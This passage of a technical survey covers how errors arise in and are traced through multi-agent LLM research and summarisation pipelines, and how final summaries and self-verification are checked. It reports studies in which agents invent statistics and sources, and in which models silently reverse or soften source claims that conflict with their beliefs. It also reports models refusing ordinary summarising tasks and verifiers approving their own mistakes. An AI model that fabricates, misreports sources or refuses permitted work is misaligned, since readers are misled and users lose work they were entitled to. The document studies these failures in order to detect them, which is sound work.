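In the book summaries, the tracing method traced 20% of the errors to the first stage, which summarized single passages, 47% to the next stage, which merged those summaries, and 32% to the final summary. Each book had only two to six summaries from the middle stage, so a small number of merging steps accounted for almost half of the errors. In GraphRAG, the most common origin was the reports on groups of related items, at 41%, followed by the final answer, at 22%.

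Nobody has checked these locations against human judgement. The human labels in both datasets show whether the sources support a claim, not where an unsupported claim arose. The versions of VeriTrail produced similar distributions, but they all follow the same rule and may make the same mistakes. For example, if evidence selection misses a sentence in an early note, a walk with *q* = 1 stops too soon and attributes the error to a later stage than the one that introduced it.

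Testing whether a method can locate an error requires runs in which people have marked the error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a collection of such runs, drawn from 2,790 runs of research agents. Of these, 1,890 contained at least one error in an identifiable stretch. The researchers kept 1,000 in which the error had clear boundaries and the evidence of it appeared in the run. This selection makes the labels more reliable but excludes less clear cases that developers would also encounter.

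### Testing one agent against its own inputs

VeriTrail traces the same claim back through the pipeline. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, instead tests each agent's sentences against the inputs that agent received. The test assumes that these inputs are correct and properly cited, so the agent must write only what they support and pass on the citations attached to them.

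A judge model, GPT-5 mini, applies the test to one sentence at a time, and the first failure decides the label:

1. The model copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence, and a program confirms that the copies are exact. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination.
2. The test removes the passages that have no citation. If the others no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
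3. If the sentence has no citation of its own, the error is uncited output.
4. The test keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is insufficient citations.

The labels lead to different repairs. In one report, the agent that wrote the final text paraphrased a letter to shareholders of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway but dropped the citation from the notes. This was uncited output, and restoring the citation would fix it. In another case, an agent wrote that a billion-dollar investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The release gave the amount but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent hadn't cited. If the agent had made up the percentage, there would have been no source to cite.

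To find the origin of an error, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the final report that its cited sources don't support. They apply the local test to the agent that wrote it. If the sentence fails, that agent is at fault and the search ends. If it passes, they apply the same test to the agents that wrote the supporting passages, and continue until they find a faulty agent or reach the original documents.

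One of their examples passed through three agents. A search tool's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases, although none of the retrieved pages contained this. A researcher agent repeated the statement in its notes and cited those pages. The final report summarised the notes and kept the citations, so a reader would have seen citations to real articles on the right subject. The last two agents passed the local test because each had followed its input. The trace therefore ended at the search tool, which had made the statement up.

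Because this method tests a new sentence at each step, it can flag a detail that the report no longer contains. In another example, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling computing resources, including the commands, and the report reduced it to a vague remark about scheduling. VeriTrail would trace only that remark, whereas the local test flags the invented commands.

### Three research systems

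Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a benchmark of research reports in May 2026. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters.

The researchers used 20 questions and measured citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They also sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question and tested them locally:

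| System and agent | Model | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors that began there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q searcher, summary of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
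| MS-Agent researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents that worked on one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's one-page summaries were almost always correct, and the excerpts that AI-Q and MS-Agent copied from single pages failed 3.8% and 6.4% of the time. TrajectoryKit's one-page summaries were worse, but much better than the rest of that system's output. AI-Q's search summaries, which drew on several pages at once, failed 62% of the time. Similarly, most errors in VeriTrail's book summaries arose when the system merged texts.

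Low citation recall can have very different causes. Among the errors that began with MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% concerned citations. Some MS-Agent reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers cannot open, instead of the web pages the notes were based on. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. AI-Q fell between the two, with hallucinations making up about 31% of its errors.

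### How a fairly accurate agent can cause most errors

AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as its researchers, yet it introduced 200 of the 236 errors that the search traced. This is partly because everything in the report passes through the orchestrator, so its mistakes reach the reader directly. A researcher's mistake matters only if the orchestrator uses that part of the notes.

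Few of the earlier agents' mistakes reached the final report, according to a rough calculation. For every 100 report sentences that need a citation, the orchestrator gets about 31 wrong. If those are 84.7% of the errors, earlier agents account for only about 6 more, even though the researchers got 71% of their sampled sentences wrong. The orchestrator may have picked the better-supported parts of the notes. Some faulty notes may also have led to sentences that passed the final check, because that check used the full pages, while the researchers received only excerpts and search summaries.

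The search rule also tends to attribute errors to later steps in the pipeline. The search works backward and stops at the first faulty agent it finds, so it attributes the error to the orchestrator even if the note the orchestrator used was also wrong. The result is compatible with the study of failed runs described earlier, in which the typical error entered early, because that study looked for the earliest mistake behind a failure rather than the latest.

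A developer therefore needs both columns of the table. Someone who saw only the mistake rates might repair AI-Q's researchers first, although most of their mistakes never reach the report. The rates are still useful because the origins don't show how unreliable the notes are, which could matter if a later version of the orchestrator relied on them more heavily.

### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to make two changes to AI-Q, and tested each separately on 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with the raw excerpts from the pages the notes cited, because the excerpts were the most reliable text in the system. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use uncited information.

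| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five points and left the quality score almost unchanged. The gain is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. There is firmer evidence that the instruction worked as intended in the orchestrator's errors, where the share that were sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% after the change.

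The orchestrator's share of all errors also fell, from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researchers' share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The researchers didn't necessarily get worse, because when one agent causes fewer errors, the others account for a larger share of the total.

### How far to trust the labels

To check the local test, two annotators independently labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. The method gave the same label as the annotators in 76% of cases. In 75% of the relevant cases, it also chose the same supporting passages, which determine where the search goes next.

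Tracing an error back through several agents depends on several such judgements. If each were right 76% of the time, independently of the others, two in a row would both be right 58% of the time, and three in a row 44%. The real figures may be better, since the search can find the right agent even if it gives the error the wrong label. Still, tracing an error in AI-Q to the orchestrator usually takes one local test, while tracing it to a researcher or searcher takes two or more, so the origins furthest from the final report are the least certain.

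Differences between models also weaken the comparison between agents. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the agents that feed it, so its lower hallucination rate may come from the model rather than the role. Hirsch and colleagues think the model is the more likely explanation. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and most of each agent's mistakes were hallucinations. Separating the two effects would require running one system several times with different models in the same roles.

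But model strength can't explain everything in the table. Within TrajectoryKit, the same model made mistakes in 14.9% of its one-page summaries and 92.5% of its report sentences. In MS-Agent, the smallest model had the lowest error rate, perhaps because it had the easiest job. The type of error may depend mainly on the model, but the number of errors seems to depend also on the task.

### Reading the whole log at once

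A simpler approach is to give a model the log of a failed run and ask which step went wrong. *CatchBench* (2026) tested this on general agent tasks, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45% of the runs, compared with 21% for the best method that used only the structure of the run. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did little better, naming the decisive step 45% to 50% of the time in repeated tests.

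These figures are not directly comparable with the 76% agreement for the local test, which judges one sentence against a limited set of inputs. But the local test is an easier task, which is a good reason to prefer a series of local tests. A model that reads the whole log has to find the error and work out its consequences in a single pass, and in the whole-log test, shortening the steps may also have removed the relevant text.

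### Keeping the records that tracing needs

All these methods depend on saved intermediate outputs, which users of commercial systems often can't get. To audit the full process of six research agents, five of them commercial, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct the sequence of plans, searches and summaries from what the products displayed on their web pages. Their audit, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, therefore missed any step that a product didn't display.

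Even a partial record can narrow down the cause of an error. When a report's cited page didn't support a claim, Zhan and colleagues compared the claim with everything else the agent had retrieved. They counted it as a misattribution if another page supported it and as a fabrication if none did. On 100 questions chosen because they tended to provoke errors, 10% to 15% of the agents' claims were fabrications and 7% to 21% were misattributions. Checking only the cited page would not have distinguished the two, and a misattribution may need only a new citation.

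A developer who controls the pipeline can attach the record to each claim as it passes between steps. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through chains of five small models, each writing a summary for the next. In the ordinary version, a model received only the previous model's text. In the other, it received a structured record containing the claim, its support status, source and evidence, and the history of earlier steps.

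When one model filled all five positions, 62.7% of the claims kept their original meaning through the ordinary chain, compared with 97.0% through the chain with records. In an ordinary chain of five different models, 31.3% did. A claim that keeps its meaning is easier to trace because the version in the summary still matches the version in the notes.

Some of this improvement may come from the format, because the records had a separate field for the claim, which a model could copy, while the ordinary chain asked for free text. At each step, 6% to 16% of the models' outputs also failed to preserve the source, status, evidence or history in the records correctly. A pipeline can avoid that loss by having ordinary code store the source and history under a fixed identifier, so the models never have to rewrite them.

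## Checking the combined summary against the original question

A combined summary can fail its reader even if the sources support every statement in it. To find such failures, a summary check has to ask four separate questions:

- Does the summary answer the user's question?
- Does it keep the parts of the task results that matter?
- Do its parts agree with one another?
- Do its conclusions follow from the task results?

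The bus example shows why all four still need checking even when the task checks are perfect. In its second error, the last call had three correct task results but ranked the cities by tonnes, so the summary named City B when the user had asked about shares. The summary also left out the percentages, so the reader couldn't see that City C's 35% was the largest. If a table further down had given them, it would have contradicted the opening sentence, which named City B. And if the summary had concluded that City B's policy worked best, the task results wouldn't have supported that, because City B cut the smallest share of the three.

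Each kind of summary check needs different inputs, and researchers have tested some much more than others:

| Check | Input | What it can find | How far its accuracy is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges the summary against the request | Request and summary | An answer to the wrong question | Compared with human judgements for one narrow version |
| Key-fact or question-and-answer test | List of facts or questions, and summary | Missing facts | Measured for key facts, with very uneven results |
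| Required-section check | List of sections, and summary | Missing or empty sections | Exact for presence, blind to content |
| Comparison of numbers and names | Task results with their labels | Contradictions | Proposed, with results mainly on summary quality |
| A model judges each conclusion | Conclusion and all the results behind it | Conclusions that don't follow | Proposed, with accuracy figures only from human experts |

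### Judging the summary against the request

The simplest check is to give a model the request and the summary and ask whether the summary answers the request. *FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) describes a table-summary system that uses a panel of three models for this. One model writes an SQL query and a text template. Ordinary software then runs the query on the table and fills the template with the results. The panel (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3) votes on each intermediate product and on the final summary.

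For the vote on the summary, each model receives the user's request, the summary, and the names and types of the table's columns. It doesn't receive the table's rows, because the system is meant to keep private data away from outside models. The models are told to assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness, but they can't judge accuracy from these inputs. In the bus example, the panel could notice that a summary gives tonnes when the user asked for shares, but it couldn't check a claim that City B made the largest cut by share, because it wouldn't have the figures.

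A human review of 200 examples found that 97% of the SQL queries matched the meaning of the request and 94% returned the right results. The templates reported those results correctly in 98% of cases. About 6% of the queries the panel had approved gave wrong results. As in the cardiology study, the false acceptance rate could be much higher than 6%. The review covered only the panel's votes on the earlier stages, so the error rate of its vote on the final summary is unknown.

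Mixing models is a sensible precaution because a model tends to prefer its own output. Using three copies of GPT-4o-mini instead of a mixed panel led to slightly lower scores on eight of nine measures of overlap with reference summaries. The mixed panel may also have done better because its other two members were stronger models than GPT-4o-mini.

A judge can too easily accept an answer just because it is on the right topic. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that applies a stricter test to each sub-answer. The verifier receives the sub-question, the conditions a right answer must meet, the proposed answer, the cited evidence and earlier findings. It accepts the answer only if the evidence supports it and rules out plausible alternatives. One example question is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. If an agent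 proposed Ronald Reagan as the president, the verifier would reject the answer because he wasn't in office in September 1978.

A developer could extend this test to the final answer. In the bus example, the verifier would check whether the figures rule out City C as the city with the largest percentage cut. They don't, so the verifier would reject City B as the answer.

On a set of 150 difficult questions, verification raised the system's accuracy by 16 points over a version without a verifier or citation checks. That gain includes the effect of up to five retries after a rejection, so it doesn't show how often the verifier's verdicts were right. Turali and colleagues acknowledge that checking findings one at a time can't guarantee that the plan covers the whole question. If a plan left out City C, the answers about the other two cities could pass and the pipeline would still name the wrong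 city.

### Faithful answers that miss the request

A high faithfulness score is weak evidence that an answer kept to the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, tested this with 1,024 questions based on physics, biology and history textbooks. Each question asked for one kind of explanation, such as the economic causes of Rome's fall. On average, the textbooks contained about two explanations that fitted the request and three that were true but outside it. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recorded which of these explanations appeared in each answer.

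The researchers ran the test without documents and then with exactly the right ones. "On request" below is the share of explanations in an answer that fitted the request:

| Model | Faithfulness without documents | Faithfulness with documents | On request without documents | On request with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.0% | 67.5% | 39.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 47.5% |
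| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 51.4% | 39.9% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.7% | 65.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

An answer that gave every explanation would score 41.4% on the last measure, so even with ideal documents the models were only a little more selective than that. Explicitly telling them to leave out other perspectives raised GPT-5's score to 52.3% but lowered the other three models' scores.

A widely used relevance score, which measures how similar an answer is to its question, did not detect the problem. GPT-5's answers strayed most when it had no documents, yet they scored 0.657, compared with 0.650 when it had them. An explanation of Rome's fall about the army is about as similar to the question as one about the currency.

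The judge agreed with human annotators on 82.7% of 220 decisions about whether an explanation was present. Few other checks against a request have a measured accuracy. The benchmark may be stricter than many users would be, since they might welcome a sentence on the army. Kim and Kim didn't measure how well experts would do. The result matters most for requests with firm limits, such as a legal analysis under one doctrine or a ranking by share rather than tonnes.

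### Finding what the summary leaves out

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a missing fact leaves no sentence for a verifier to examine. The check therefore has to start from a list of facts the summary should contain, which in a pipeline can come from the task results. In a key-fact test, a model looks for each fact in the summary and reports the share it finds, called recall. A question-and-answer test turns the facts into questions, such as "By what share did City C cut its emissions?", and gives them to a model that can read only the summary. If the model can't answer a question, the summary is probably missing that fact.

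HAMLET, the method that Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, applies a key-fact test at three levels of detail. The researchers divided 16 novels into short stretches and had GPT-4o list each stretch's main theme, supporting points and specific details. Six models from 2024 then read each whole book and wrote summaries in answer to questions about particular stretches. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest:

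| Level of key fact | Recall, questions about meaning | Recall, questions about events |
|---|---|---|
| Main theme | 76% to 90% | 77% to 95% |
| Supporting points | 43% to 54% | 43% to 64% |
| Specific details | 11% to 27% | 15% to 38% |

Much of this decline is expected, because HAMLET counts every key fact equally and a good summary leaves most details out. The result is still a concern for pipelines, because the answer to a question can be a detail, such as the single percentage in the bus example. Longer summaries did not have noticeably higher recall, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the missing details.

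Recall and faithfulness can also move in opposite directions. When Deng and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version trained to reason at length, the reasoning version's recall was 7 points lower and its faithfulness was 13 points higher. A developer who chose between them by faithfulness alone would get less complete summaries.

GPT-4o's decisions about whether a summary contained a key fact matched expert labels 98.1% of the time, compared with 86.8% for crowd workers. Omissions are much harder to detect when only one fact is missing from an otherwise complete summary. Karkehabadi and colleagues made 80 pairs of summaries that differed in this way and measured how well several checks told them apart. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a check rates a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best check that compared the fact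 with the summary, a small entailment model, scored only 0.64. The two studies used different judges as well as different omissions, so a stronger model might close some of the gap.

Their own method changes the source instead. If the source says nearly three quarters of schools did well, the method changes this to two thirds and compares the probability a language model assigns to the same summary before and after the change. A summary that includes the figure should become less probable, while one that omits it should hardly change. With several replacements per fact, the method scored 0.76–0.83, depending on the model. However, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities. With one replacement per fact, adjusting for this lowered the scores from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62, so the method partly detects wording shared by the source and the summary.

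Similarly, models that judge AI-written clinical notes can check what a note contains but are poor at noticing what it lacks, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Asking them whether each expected fact is present works better. Most of the improvement came from requiring a fixed verdict on every fact and applying a rule to those verdicts, while the list of facts by itself helped less. The method still fails when the missing fact appears in another form elsewhere in the note.

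### Deciding which omissions matter

A check that flagged every omission from the sources would flag almost every summary, so it also needs a standard of importance. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) bases this standard on doctors' past behaviour, using 5,000 hospital admissions to train a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in the summary. For a new AI-written summary, the system selects the 100 sentences with the highest predicted chance of inclusion, and a language model checks whether the summary covers them.

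Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a system that asked a language model to judge importance. This is a generous standard, since only one clinician had to agree. The review doesn't show how many omissions the system missed.

The count also depends on the reviewer's instructions, just as the Reddit audit's rates depended on the verifier. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same 1,295 suspected errors of all kinds in AI-written clinical notes, with two different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject every finding it defensibly could, and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction. A pipeline's developer can write a narrower standard than a hospital can, because the user's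 question shows what matters. For the bus question, a check can require the summary to include the percentage for each of the three cities.

### Fixed checks for required sections

When a summary must always contain the same sections, an ordinary program can check that they are there. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew and for compliance records. A single model call wrote each summary in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but none contained all the required content. Some sections lacked fields and others contained empty lists, so an incoming crew might have seen no pending tasks even if the log listed several.

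The engineers then checked whether the value of each output field already existed in the log. More than half did, including times and severity levels, so ordinary code now copies them. The model only makes judgements, such as which section an entry belongs in. On 15 synthetic logs, this redesign raised the share of summaries with all required content from 0% to 47%.

All the remaining failures involved shifts for which the operator had logged no system conditions. The engineers changed the code so that, for these shifts, it adds an entry recording what it examined and that it found nothing. The share rose to 73%, then to 100% after further fixes. Readers can now tell whether a shift was uneventful or the model dropped the section.

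The 100% means that every section had content, which the design almost guarantees because code fills any section that would otherwise be empty. It doesn't measure whether the model put each entry in the right section or included every task from the handover notes. A required-section check on the bus summary could confirm that it has a row for each city, but would accept a row with the wrong figure.

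### Claims that the writer softens or reverses

A final writer can also include a claim but change its meaning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) examines what happens when a source contradicts what the model believes. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one and conflicted with them in the other. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a clearly separate disclaimer.

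Every model reported the conflicting claims less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully reported 66.7% of them. The gap was close to zero on topics where models had no firm belief, such as contested political questions.

Some summaries turned "confirmed" into "claims", added words such as "debunked" that the source didn't contain, or presented the source as satire. In other cases, the model refused the task. The most damaging summaries stated the opposite of the source without any sign of a change. The large version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed 6.2% of conflicting claims on safety and social topics before it was trained on human-style preferences between answers, and 46.9% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 1.3% of such claims but refused to summarise 46.6%. A pipeline can detect a refusal much more easily than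 a reversed claim, which looks like any other sentence.

These documents were artificial and deliberately provocative. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of cases, but they mostly softened the claim, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed it. The problem should be rare in a pipeline that reads ordinary reports, and more common in one that has to state what false, outdated or disputed sources say.

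Instructions don't reliably fix this problem. Telling the models to report the source faithfully helped most of them but made five of fifteen worse. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim with an explicit disclaimer, which the new instruction prohibited.

The check has to compare the summary with the task result and confirm that the claim has the same direction and degree of certainty in both. A verifier that checks whether the summary is true would approve a silent correction, and one that shares the writer's belief may overlook it. If the pipeline should also warn readers about false sources, the warning can go in a separate sentence.

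### Contradictions between task results

The summary can also hide a disagreement between two sources if the writer includes only the claim it rates as more likely. Suppose one note gives City B's 2024 emissions as 720 tonnes and another gives 540. If each note matches its own source, both pass the task checks, but the summary may include only one of the numbers.

A program can find this conflict if each task result stores the place, quantity, date and unit along with the value. It groups the entries that share these labels and flags those with different values. It can also compare names, such as when two notes name different people as the head of one agency. The labels must be consistent, because the program won't compare "bus emissions" in one note with "transit fleet carbon" in another. It can also flag two correct figures as a conflict when they cover different things, such as all buses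 and diesel buses only. That difference is still worth flagging, since a ranking would be unfair if one city's figure covered only its diesel buses.

A language model can look for contradictions in ordinary prose. In *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization*, Vuong, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a model to extract people, places and other items from a set of documents, along with the relations between them, some of which mark conflicting information. The system drops relations in which the model has low confidence, groups the rest by theme, and passes the marked conflicts to the model that writes the summary.

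Marking conflicts before the writing stage is a good design, because the writer can then report both figures. The paper's main results compare the finished summaries with those of other systems, but a good summary score doesn't show what share of the contradictions the system found. To measure that share, a developer would need to plant known contradictions in the documents and count how many the system marks.

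### Conclusions that combine several results

Tests of Kosmos, an AI research system from Edison Scientific, allow a direct comparison between single findings and conclusions. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that the system runs many data analyses and literature searches, then combines the results in reports that cite code or a paper for every statement. They asked scientists to mark 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis in their own way or search the literature.

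The published percentages match these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

The figure for interpretation is based on only 19 statements from three reports, and its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%. Even so, the overall accuracy of 79.4% is a poor guide to how accurate the conclusions are, and those are often what a reader wants most.

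Some of the difference could come from errors in the findings that a conclusion combines. If an interpretation relied on two data analyses and one finding from the literature, and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 60% of the time (0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821). Mitchener and colleagues suggest another cause, that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. Independent evaluators also noted that Kosmos makes overly strong claims.

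In one of the paper's case studies, the conclusion went further than the data supported, although checking each number against the data would have found nothing wrong. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and its figures for the 15 most affected chemicals were almost identical to those of the original researchers. It then ruled out that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch and concluded that it was recycling them. But the data recorded only the amounts present at one moment. Telling the two processes apart would require measurements over time, so Mitchener and colleagues do not treat that part of the conclusion as definitive.

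A verifier judging such a conclusion needs every relevant result, including any that the summary left out. It also has to identify assumptions that no source states, such as that two cities measured emissions the same way. And it has to consider whether another conclusion would fit the same results, which is the second half of PANINI-DR's test. A pipeline could help by making the writer list the task results behind each conclusion, but the list would omit any result the writer overlooked.

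Mitchener and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no automated method could reliably judge whether a Kosmos claim was accurate, novel and significant. Some conclusions are much easier to check. A program can recompute the three percentage cuts and confirm that City C ranks first. But it can't confirm that City C's policy caused the fall, because none of the three task results contains evidence about the cause.

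## What a model misses when it checks its own work

In many pipelines, the same model writes a task result or summary and then judges it. One research system described earlier uses Qwen3-32B as planner, researcher and verifier. This self-verification needs little extra code and no second supplier, but a model that misread a table the first time may misread it again and mark the result as checked.

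### When checking is easier than producing

The argument for self-verification is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Verification Mirage* points out that solving an equation may take several steps, while checking a proposed solution may only mean substituting it back in. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of the prime factors of a large number, which are hard to find but easy to confirm by multiplication. A model that often fails at such a task could still judge its own attempts reliably.

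In both examples the check is a different and shorter calculation, so there is no reason to expect the same mistake. Many questions can't be checked this way. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably approve that answer, because the check relies on the same memory.

Self-verification therefore helps only if the check adds information that the first attempt lacked. A summary check can do this when the writer worked from notes and the verifier reads the original documents. It is much less likely to do so when the verifier receives the same text and answers the same question as the writer.

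### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of a check as verifier gain. This is the share of accepted answers that are correct (the verifier's precision) minus the share of all answers that are correct (the solver's accuracy). In the invented set of 100 claims from the first section, 90 were correct. The verifier accepted 85, of which 81 (95.3%) were correct, so its gain is 95.3% − 90%, or 5.3 percentage points.

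With *p*, *d* and *f* again standing for the share of claims that are wrong, the share of those that the verifier catches and its false rejection rate, the gain is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *d*)] − (1 − *p*).

The gain is positive exactly when *d* is larger than *f*, that is, when the verifier flags wrong claims more often than correct ones. A verifier that flags 30% of both wrong and correct claims looks strict but produces no gain. The gain can't exceed *p*, the share of claims that are wrong, so checking claims that are 90% correct can add at most 10 percentage points.

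Verifier gain does not account for the harm of rejecting correct work. The verifier in the example flags nine correct claims, and a pipeline that deleted every flagged claim would lose all nine. Lu and colleagues designed the measure for systems that keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one, where a false rejection only leads to another attempt. They tested that procedure with 144 pairings of solver and verifier and found that the calculated gain predicted the real improvement well, especially when they allowed ten attempts rather than three.

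### Checks by the same model, its relatives and other families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Their main comparison used 21 post-trained models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families.

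The average gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to accept a wrong answer from themselves or a model in the same family, though slightly less likely to accept one from another family.

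The researchers offer two explanations, one of which is that a verifier tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own. They converted each solution into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured how similar each solver's solutions were to the verifier's. Across 132 pairs of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own.

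The other explanation is that some models already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a separate check to find. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These last two families were also the ones that gained something from a separate self-check. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the phrases alone don't establish whether the checks corrected anything.

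Strong models may succeed at checking other families partly because most of the answers they check come from weaker models. When a strong model checks itself, all the answers come from a strong model. Weaker models make more errors, which leaves more room for a gain, and their errors are easier to spot. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the models that wrote the answers got better, verifiers caught a much smaller share of their errors. With strong writers, replacing a small verifier (Qwen2.5-7B) with a much stronger one (GPT-4o) sometimes brought almost no further gain.

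When only the generating model in a pipeline is upgraded, a verifier that caught most of the old model's errors may therefore catch a smaller share of the new model's, even though the new model makes fewer errors overall.

### Facts that a model has to remember

The gains in Lu and colleagues' tests also depended on the task. They were largest for mathematics and logic, including Sudoku, where checking a completed grid only requires applying the rules. They were smaller for factual questions, because confirming a remembered fact takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

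Self-checks of remembered facts can still catch some errors. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions without any documents, then showed it its answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of all its answers were right, about 82% of those it accepted must have been right, a verifier gain of roughly 6 points out of a possible 24.5. A second attempt raised the model's accuracy to 79.2%.

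The researchers compare this to the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A person who can't produce the right name may still notice that the one they just gave sounds wrong. The model was also better at rejecting plausible wrong answers it hadn't produced than its own errors, which is partly expected because its errors are the wrong answers it found most convincing.

The same rates imply that about five in six of the model's flags were right. A developer could therefore take a rejection from such a check quite seriously but treat an acceptance as weak evidence.

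When a pipeline has sources, the verifier can look facts up instead of recalling them. It doesn't need to know City B's bus emissions if it has the right document. But it still has to read that document correctly, and a model can repeat its reading errors just as it can repeat its memory errors.

### Accepting its own errors about an image

*Verification Mirage* tests this kind of repeated misreading with medical images, which the model can see both when it answers and when it checks. Six open models answered questions from five collections of medical images. Each then judged its own answers in a new call that didn't include the original conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

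A lenient verifier might accept wrong answers from any model, so the researchers also had every model judge the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. After controlling for each verifier's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were to all verifiers, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the verifier had written it. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted half of comparable errors from other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

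This is stronger evidence of a bias towards a model's own errors than the comparison between families, because it adjusts for how convincing each model's errors are.

The researchers then tested two possible causes. The first was that seeing the proposed answer influences the verifier. They had the models answer the questions again with the first answer hidden, but the misreading usually persisted. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it.

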